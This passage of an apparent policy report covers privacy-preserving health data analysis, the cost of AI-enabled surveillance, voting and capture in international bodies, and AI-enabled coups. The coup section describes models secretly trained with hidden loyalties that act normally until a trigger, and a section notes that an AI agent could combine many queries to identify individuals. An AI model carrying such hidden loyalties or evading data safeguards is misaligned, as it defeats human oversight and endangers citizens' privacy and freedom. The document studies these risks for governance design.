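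*The epidemiological impact of the NHS COVID-19 App* (Wymant, Ferretti and colleagues, 2021) estimates in two ways how many cases the app prevented from its launch to the end of December 2020. The first method multiplies the number of warnings by the share of recipients who were probably infected and by how far a warning was likely to change their behaviour, which gives 284,000 cases (range 108,000 to 450,000). The second compares neighbouring areas that were alike except in how many people used the app, which gives 594,000 (range 317,000 to 914,000).

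England and Wales recorded 1.9 million cases in that period, so the app prevented about 13 or 24 per cent of the cases that would otherwise have occurred. The comparison of areas could exaggerate the effect if people who installed the app were also more careful in other ways. A change to the app's settings at the end of October provides better evidence that the app itself reduced cases, because it produced 2.9 times as many warnings per infected user and the estimated effect rose by a factor of 2.4 to 2.8. *Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales* (Kendall, Tsallis and colleagues, 2023) estimates that the app prevented about a million cases and 9,600 deaths in its first year.

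The app's privacy protections made these estimates less certain. The app sent researchers only anonymous totals, so Kendall and colleagues had to estimate how many people followed its advice and how many would have heard from a human tracer anyway. The health service also could not tell who had received a warning, so it could not check whether they stayed at home.

Decentralised apps did not always do this well. *The epidemiological impact of the Canadian COVID Alert app* estimates that Canada's app prevented at most 10,894 infections and 101 deaths between March and July 2021, in the six provinces where people used it most. The British results show that an app can save thousands of lives without a central list of contacts, but not how many a centralised app with the same number of users would have saved.

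Decentralisation also leaves a gap in privacy. Someone who has met only one person all day can guess who caused a warning, and a determined snooper could do the same on a larger scale by recording the time and place of every code.

### Analysing records without handing them over

Contact tracing needs little more than data on who was near whom, while medical research needs detailed records. Researchers have several ways to use those records without collecting them in one place or seeing them directly.

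When hospitals use federated learning, a central server sends each of them the same starting model. Each hospital trains the model on its own patients' records, which never leave the hospital, and returns only the changes to the model's weights. The server averages these changes, usually giving more influence to hospitals with more patients, and sends out the improved model for another round.

Twenty hospitals and research centres around the world used this method in 2020 for the EXAM study, which Dayan and colleagues published the following year. Their model used chest X-rays, vital signs and laboratory results to predict how much oxygen a COVID-19 patient would need. On a standard measure of accuracy, it scored on average 16 per cent higher than models trained at a single hospital. A comparison with a model trained on one pooled database would be more relevant to centralised capability,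 but the hospitals could not create such a database lawfully or quickly.

Federated learning still exposes some information, because an attacker can sometimes reconstruct an image from the changes it caused in the model. In the EXAM study, the model did about as well when hospitals sent only a quarter of the changes, which gives an attacker less to work with. Hospitals can also encrypt their contributions so that the server sees only the total, but this makes it harder to notice a hospital that sends faulty or malicious changes. Staff at every site also have to put their records into the same format before training, and the slowest hospital can hold up the others.

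OpenSAFELY, which researchers at Oxford and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine set up in early 2020, lets researchers analyse English family doctors' records without moving them. A researcher writes a program and tests it on invented patient records. The program then runs on the real records, with names and addresses removed, inside the secure data centres of the companies that store them. Before releasing the resulting tables, staff check them and remove small counts that could identify someone. The confidential checks proposed for AI training would similarly release only a result.

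The first version of OpenSAFELY took about six weeks to build. Within months it had linked the records of 17 million adults to nearly 11,000 COVID-19 deaths and measured how age, deprivation and various illnesses affected the risk. OpenSAFELY also publishes every program that researchers run, so outsiders can see if someone uses the records for an unapproved purpose. These safeguards slow researchers down, since they cannot browse the records to find out why a program failed and have to wait for staff to check their results. Analyses of rare diseases also lose detail when staff remove small numbers from the results.

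OpenSAFELY protects patients' privacy more from researchers than from whoever runs the data centre, where the records remain in a usable form. It at first depended on emergency notices that allowed the NHS to share confidential records for work on COVID-19. Ministers meant these notices to end in September 2020 but extended them until June 2022. The service continued on a new legal basis, and in 2025 the government began opening it to research on other diseases. This changed its purpose, but ministers made the change openly, and patients can see which studies use their records.

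Even a table of totals can give someone away. If a village reports ten infections one day and eleven the next, and only one new person took a test, everyone knows the result. Differential privacy limits this by adding random noise. It compares two datasets that are identical except for one person's record. For any set of possible results S, it guarantees that

Pr[result from the first dataset is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[result from the second dataset is in S].

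The smaller ε (epsilon) is, the closer e^ε is to 1 and the less anyone can learn about that person from the result.

For example, suppose an authority asks people whether they broke quarantine, and each secretly flips a coin. Those who get heads answer truthfully. Those who get tails flip again, and say yes for heads and no for tails. Someone who broke quarantine will say yes 75 per cent of the time, and someone who did not will say yes 25 per cent of the time. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so e^ε is 3 and ε is about 1.1. If 20 per cent of people broke quarantine, the chance that a person who answered yes is one of them is only 43 per cent, so a yes does not prove that someone broke quarantine.

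The authority can still estimate the total. If 350 people say yes, the share who broke quarantine is about 2 × 0.35 − 0.5, or 20 per cent. But the margin of error is about 6 percentage points, compared with 2.5 if everyone had told the truth. The authority would have to ask nearly six times as many people to get the same precision.

Protection also weakens with each question. If the authority repeated the survey five times and people flipped new coins each time, the ratio could reach 3^5, or 243. An organisation using differential privacy therefore has to set a total limit for ε and stop answering when it reaches that limit.

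A health authority that already holds the true figures can add much less noise, because it needs to disguise only the published total. With ε at 1, the error is typically one or two cases. That makes no difference to a city with 5,000 infections, but it could hide the first three in a small town. Differential privacy is therefore better suited to publishing statistics than to detecting an outbreak. People also still have to trust the authority with the true figures, and differential privacy cannot prevent conclusions about groups. If a study finds that smokers are at higher risk, an insurer can use that finding against a smoker who never took part.

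### What changes when AI can read everything

Monitoring what people say and write used to require a very large staff. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time employees for a population of about 16 million. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) argues that AI greatly reduces the cost and labour of large-scale surveillance.

Suppose a state stores 10,000 words a day of each person's messages and transcribed calls. At 250 words a minute, a human would need 40 minutes to read one person's daily text, so a country of 10 million would need more than 800,000 full-time readers. An AI model would process about 4.9 million tokens (words or parts of words) per person each year. At $0.10 per million tokens, the price of some small commercial models by 2025, this would cost about 49 cents per person, or $5 million for the whole country. Processing video or using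 a stronger model would cost much more, but the cost for text is already far below the $140 that Bostrom used for the freedom tag.

Planning such a system may also take less expertise. In a small exploratory study, *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026), a chatbot often helped when researchers asked it to plan surveillance, including covert surveillance. The study does not show that the plans would work, but a local official with no technical staff might find them useful.

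Old data becomes more dangerous as AI makes it easier to search. A government that collected travel histories during a pandemic might have had no practical way to search them for critics or journalists, but a later government could do it in an afternoon. Removing names offers little protection. In a 2013 study of 1.5 million phone users, four places and times were enough to single out 95 per cent of them. Deleting data on a fixed date is therefore safer than promising not to misuse it, and never pooling the data is safer still.

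Secure analysis also needs tighter limits. OpenSAFELY's staff can check the tables that human researchers request, but an AI agent could submit thousands of slightly different requests and combine the answers to identify someone. Checking each table separately would not catch this. A limit on the total amount each user can learn, as in differential privacy, would give more protection.

False alarms remain a problem with AI surveillance because plotters are rare, however many messages the software reads. AI could improve privacy in one respect, since software can search records and show an official only the few that match. Citizens would then have to trust whoever decides what the software looks for.

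## Who would control the institution

An international AI body might have the power to stop a company's training run, search health records in an emergency or run the world's strongest model. Its voting rules would determine which governments could use that power. But a member can also gain influence through money, staff or access to equipment, as happened during the UN's weapons inspections in Iraq in the 1990s.

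### How voting rules distribute power

Each state has one vote in the UN General Assembly, so states with less than a tenth of the world's population could form a two-thirds majority. Great powers cannot control such a vote and have little reason to accept its result. The Assembly was able to appoint its AI panel over American opposition partly because the panel cannot give anyone orders. The Security Council can give orders, but only if no permanent member vetoes them.

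The IAEA's founding statute gives countries with advanced nuclear technology seats on its Board of Governors without election, but no veto. Each year the outgoing board designates the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology, plus the most advanced member from any of eight regions not represented among the ten. In practice this fills 13 of the 35 seats. All the agency's members elect the other 22, with a quota for each region. Each governor has one vote. Most decisions need a simple majority of those voting, but the budget needs two-thirds. In June 2025 the board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations by 19 votes to 3, although Russia and China voted against.

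An AI body could reserve seats for the leading AI powers in the same way, but those seats might be hard to reassign as the technology spread. A history by VCDNP (2026), a research centre in Vienna, describes proposals since the 1970s to change the IAEA's board. Members adopted an amendment in 1999 to enlarge the board to 43 seats, but according to the IAEA, it had still not taken effect in 2024 because two-thirds of all members must accept it.

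The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble, gives members votes mainly in proportion to their financial contributions. Most decisions need a simple majority, but amending the IMF's founding treaty or expelling a member requires 85 per cent of the votes. The United States has about 16.5 per cent, so it can block these decisions alone. Suspending a member's voting rights takes 70 per cent. The other 190 members could in theory do this to the United States, but it could stop them with the support of just Japan, Germany and Britain.

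This veto has delayed reform. In 2010 the IMF's governors approved a package that gave emerging economies more votes, but it took effect only in January 2016, after the US Congress agreed. IMF's *Acceptances of the Proposed Amendment of the Articles of Agreement* (2017) shows that members with 94.04 per cent of the votes had accepted by then. Without the American share, the figure would have been about 77 per cent. Bretton Woods Project's *US blocks IMF voting rights redistribution* (2019) reports that the United States later blocked another redistribution that most members supported.

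However, a veto does not give a country control. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025) describes research finding that American voting power fell steeply as the required majority rose. When a decision needs 85 per cent of the votes, any group of countries with more than 15 per cent can also block what the United States wants. Campaigners have proposed a double majority, which would require a majority of both weighted votes and member states (Bretton Woods Project, 2020). This would give poorer countries more influence, but it would remove the American veto only if the 85 per cent requirement also fell.

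The table shows how each rule would apply if inspectors found that a company in the United States or China had hidden a forbidden training run and an AI body had to decide whether to order a halt. It also includes a rule from the OECD's anti-bribery treaty, whose members approve reports on one another by "consensus minus one", as a former OECD official explains in IPS Journal.

| Voting rule | Could the body order a halt? |
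|---|---|
| One state, one vote | Yes, if enough states are willing to offend a great power |
| Security Council | No, because either country could veto it |
| IAEA-style board | Yes, by a simple majority of those voting |
| IMF votes with an 85 per cent requirement | Not against the United States. China has about 6 per cent and would need allies to block it |
| Votes in proportion to AI compute, simple majority | Only if the United States agreed, since it has about three-quarters |
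| Consensus minus one | Yes, unless the accused country has at least one ally |

A vote would not make either country obey, but an IAEA-style board could put the violation on record, and other states could then impose penalties themselves. The IPS Journal article raises the further problem of whom each government would send. The committee that sets international banking standards works because its members do similar jobs at home, but few countries have an AI ministry, and those ministries cannot investigate or punish companies.

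### Capture, money and appointments

A company with no vote in an institution can still influence it by supplying experts. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) cites undue corporate influence at the WHO during the 2009 flu pandemic. Journalists reported in 2010 that experts who helped write WHO advice on stockpiling flu drugs had taken money from the manufacturers. A review committee found no evidence of wrongdoing, but it criticised the WHO for keeping the names of its emergency advisers secret.

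An AI body would probably recruit many of its testers from the companies whose systems they would test. It could make them disclose their interests, sell their shares and wait before returning to the industry, though fewer good candidates would then apply.

A large funder can threaten to stop paying. In 2002 the United States wanted to remove José Bustani, the director-general of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). It paid 22 per cent of the organisation's budget and threatened to withhold its contribution. Members dismissed Bustani by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. An international tribunal ruled the next year that the dismissal was unlawful, but by then he had a successor.

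A member state can also stop an institution from working by blocking appointments. The World Trade Organization (WTO) chooses its appeal judges by consensus. The United States blocked new appointments until, in December 2019, too few judges remained to hear a case. An AI body could avoid this by letting officials stay in post until members agreed on replacements.

Outsiders may also try to steal secrets. In 2018, Dutch authorities caught Russian intelligence officers outside the OPCW's headquarters with equipment for breaking into its wireless network. Inspectors who knew how companies built and protected their models would attract similar spying attempts.

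### How the United States used the inspectors in Iraq

The UN created a Special Commission (UNSCOM) in 1991 to eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. It relied mainly on staff whom governments lent and paid. From 1993 it installed cameras at weapons plants and research sites, eventually more than 300. Inspectors had to drive out to collect the tapes until March 1996, when UNSCOM began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio, with Iraq's consent.

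Gellman (1999) reported in The Washington Post that the American technicians who built the radio relays were intelligence operatives. They hid antennas in the relays to intercept the Iraqi army's microwave links. Most of the messages concerned ordinary troops, not forbidden weapons. US officials had considered the risk that discovery would discredit arms inspections, but they went ahead because they thought discovery was unlikely.

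UNSCOM's leaders had known about a separate operation that listened to Iraqi units hiding weapons. But according to Gellman's unnamed sources, Washington told only their American deputy about the antennas. In CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*, a White House spokesman acknowledged that the United States had gathered intelligence but would not say whether it had told UNSCOM.

Rolf Ekeus, who led UNSCOM until 1997, doubted the story because Iraqi technicians often took the relays apart and would have noticed anything odd. If Gellman's sources were right, the technicians missed the antennas. AI inspections could have the same problem, since one proposed safeguard is to let the host country dismantle a sample of the monitoring devices.

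Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying, and the reports made the accusation much more believable. When the first reports appeared in January 1999, the United Nations' *Secretary-General Replies to 'Washington Post' Story on UNSCOM* (1999) described the allegations as rumours but said that, if true, they would damage disarmament work in Iraq and elsewhere. The Arms Control Association thought the reports might have "fatally undermined" UNSCOM's credibility. The reports were only part of the reason UNSCOM collapsed. Iraq had already shut the inspectors out after American and British air strikes in December 1998, and UN weapons inspectors did not return until November 2002.

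The new inspectorate had stronger protections. Under the plan in United Nations (2000), most of its staff would be UN employees, who may not take instructions from any government. The Los Angeles Times (2000) noted that the inspectorate would have no deputy chairman, a post that an American had always held. According to the Iraq Inquiry, a UN panel had also recommended that intelligence flow "one-way only", so governments could give the inspectors information but get none back. The Mail & Guardian counted 270 inspectors from 44 countries, including 27 Americans.

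UN inspectors found no banned stockpiles in Iraq, but the United States and its allies invaded in March 2003 anyway. Independent staff can make an inspectorate more trustworthy, but a powerful member can still reject its findings. An AI inspectorate would also struggle to find experts from a wide range of countries.

### Using the institution to seize power

A small group inside an AI institution, or in the government of its host country, could try to use AI to take over a state. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, examines how this might happen. It starts from the fact that anyone seizing power has so far needed many people to cooperate. In August 1991, for example, Soviet hardliners detained President Mikhail Gorbachev, but special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament and the coup collapsed within three days. Sufficiently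 advanced AI could do the work of soldiers and officials without refusing.

Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this could become possible. Leaders might openly deploy AI that obeys only them. Someone might secretly train a model to serve them, and that model could pass its loyalty on to later models it helped build. Or a small group might have exclusive access to AI far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion, cyberattacks or weapons design.

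A joint laboratory with a legal monopoly would, by design, have exclusive access to advanced AI. An official could declare a crisis and use emergency powers as legal cover to take over other countries' compute and order rival models shut down, leaving opponents with no comparable systems.

Future AI systems may be able to replace an army, but no current system could. Staff from many countries might also notice a plot, but they would find it hard to detect a secret loyalty in a model that behaved normally until it received a particular signal.

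Without international oversight, a few companies and their home governments would hold the advanced models. Companies have no armies and must obey national courts, and competition stops any one of them from having the only advanced AI. But their internal checks can be weak. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but he returned within five days, after most employees threatened to leave. Rost adopts a test under which an organisation is accountable if outsiders can observe what it does, demand an explanation and impose consequences. Voluntary company commitments may give outsiders some information, but they seldom let them impose consequences.

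An international inspectorate that never held a model would add little to the risk of a coup, and could reduce it by checking models for secret loyalties. A central emergency authority would pose some of the same risk as a joint laboratory if it could take over or switch off other people's models.

### Checks and their records

One protection is to split a digital key into several parts so that nobody can use it alone. The table assumes five holders, each with a 10 per cent chance of being corrupt and a separate 10 per cent chance of being unreachable in an emergency.

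| Key-holders required | Chance that corrupt holders could use the key | Chance that too few holders are within reach |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

Switching off a model by mistake would usually do less harm than misusing it, so one or two key holders might be enough for a shutdown and four for emergency use. This assumes that the holders act independently. If three of them answered to the same government, that government could use a key that requires three holders without anyone else's agreement.

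Split keys have a good record in routine use. Since 2010 ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet addresses, has required at least three of seven outside volunteers to attend before staff can use a master key for the address system. In February 2020 a safe would not open, which delayed one session by several days. A delay like that would matter far more if an AI agent were attacking a power grid.

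Independent auditors need their own budget. In 2005, an inquiry into the UN's oil-for-food programme found that more than 2,200 companies had made illegal payments to the Iraqi government. The UN's internal auditors had too few staff and relied on funding from the managers they were supposed to check.

The OPCW has a confidentiality commission to settle disputes over leaked secrets. States choose its 20 members from every region. The commission has apparently never had to decide a real case. That could mean that secrets are safe or that states prefer to complain privately, so the lack of cases is weak evidence that such a commission works. The commission also did not prevent leaks. In 2020, OPCW investigators concluded that two former inspectors had mishandled confidential information about a suspected chemical attack in Syria.

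Interpol, which circulates alerts about wanted people, has more experience with complaints. Anyone can ask an independent commission to delete data about them, and since 2017 its decisions have been binding on Interpol. The commission normally has nine months to decide, which can be too long. In November 2018 Thai police detained the footballer Hakeem al-Araibi on an alert requested by Bahrain, although Australia had recognised him as a refugee. Interpol soon cancelled the alert, but Thailand held him for more than two months. If an AI system wrongly flagged someone in a pandemic, that person would need an answer within days.

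Courts often cannot hold international organisations to account, because the organisations usually have immunity. UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, and nearly 10,000 people died, but American courts dismissed the victims' lawsuits. Courts have been more able to intervene when a government or the EU carries out an international decision. In 2008 the EU's highest court annulled sanctions on Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman on a UN terrorism list, because he had been given no chance to answer the evidence against him. The following year, the Security Council created an ombudsperson to review such listings. An AI treaty could therefore let national courts review emergency orders before anyone carries them out, or soon afterwards if there is no time beforehand.

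Automatic expiry limits emergency powers only if they are hard to renew. In the United States, a national emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents have renewed the one declared over Iran in 1979 for more than four decades. Israel's parliament similarly kept extending phone tracking during COVID-19. A better rule would require a vote by people who did not hold the emergency power, with a larger majority for each renewal.

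### One body or several

A single institution would have more authority but would do more damage if someone captured it. Cihon and colleagues illustrate this authority with the WTO, whose rules are so powerful that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of breaching them. Separate bodies can also work against each other. The Montreal Protocol encouraged manufacturers to replace ozone-damaging chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases and so became a problem for climate negotiators. A single body would also save money, and poorer countries would have fewer meetings to attend.

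A broad agreement takes longer to negotiate. Cihon and colleagues compare trade talks among 19 countries in 1947, which took 8 months, with a round among 125 parties that began in 1986 and took 91 months. The later talks also covered much more than tariffs, so the number of countries explains only part of the difference. A central body that failed might also discredit later attempts. Lobbyists would find a single body easier to target, although the richest companies and states can afford to send people to every meeting of a scattered system. Cihon and colleagues conclude that a central body could be better or worse than fragmentation, depending on how well it is designed.

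Governments have created many more bodies since 2020. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) cites a study of more than a hundred institutions that found no clear hierarchy and little division of labour among them. The paper also discusses how dissatisfied states create new organisations to challenge existing ones. Some states may therefore not want these institutions to coordinate, which makes it less likely that the scattered system will organise itself.

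*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews proposals to work with existing bodies, including one for an expert group that would informally help them share information and agree on goals. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) argues that this can work for commercial AI but not for military AI, which rival powers develop in separate blocs, a divide that better institutional design would not close. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review of a book by Maas, adds that states, international bodies and companies have different kinds of power and no common plan, so it makes little sense to ask what "we" should build.

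Different bodies could also control different tasks. A chip register works best under one authority, because smugglers could exploit gaps between two. Several bodies can test models and compare their results, as the AI safety institutes already do. Emergency powers should be separate from inspection, since an inspectorate that could also take over data centres would have to investigate itself.
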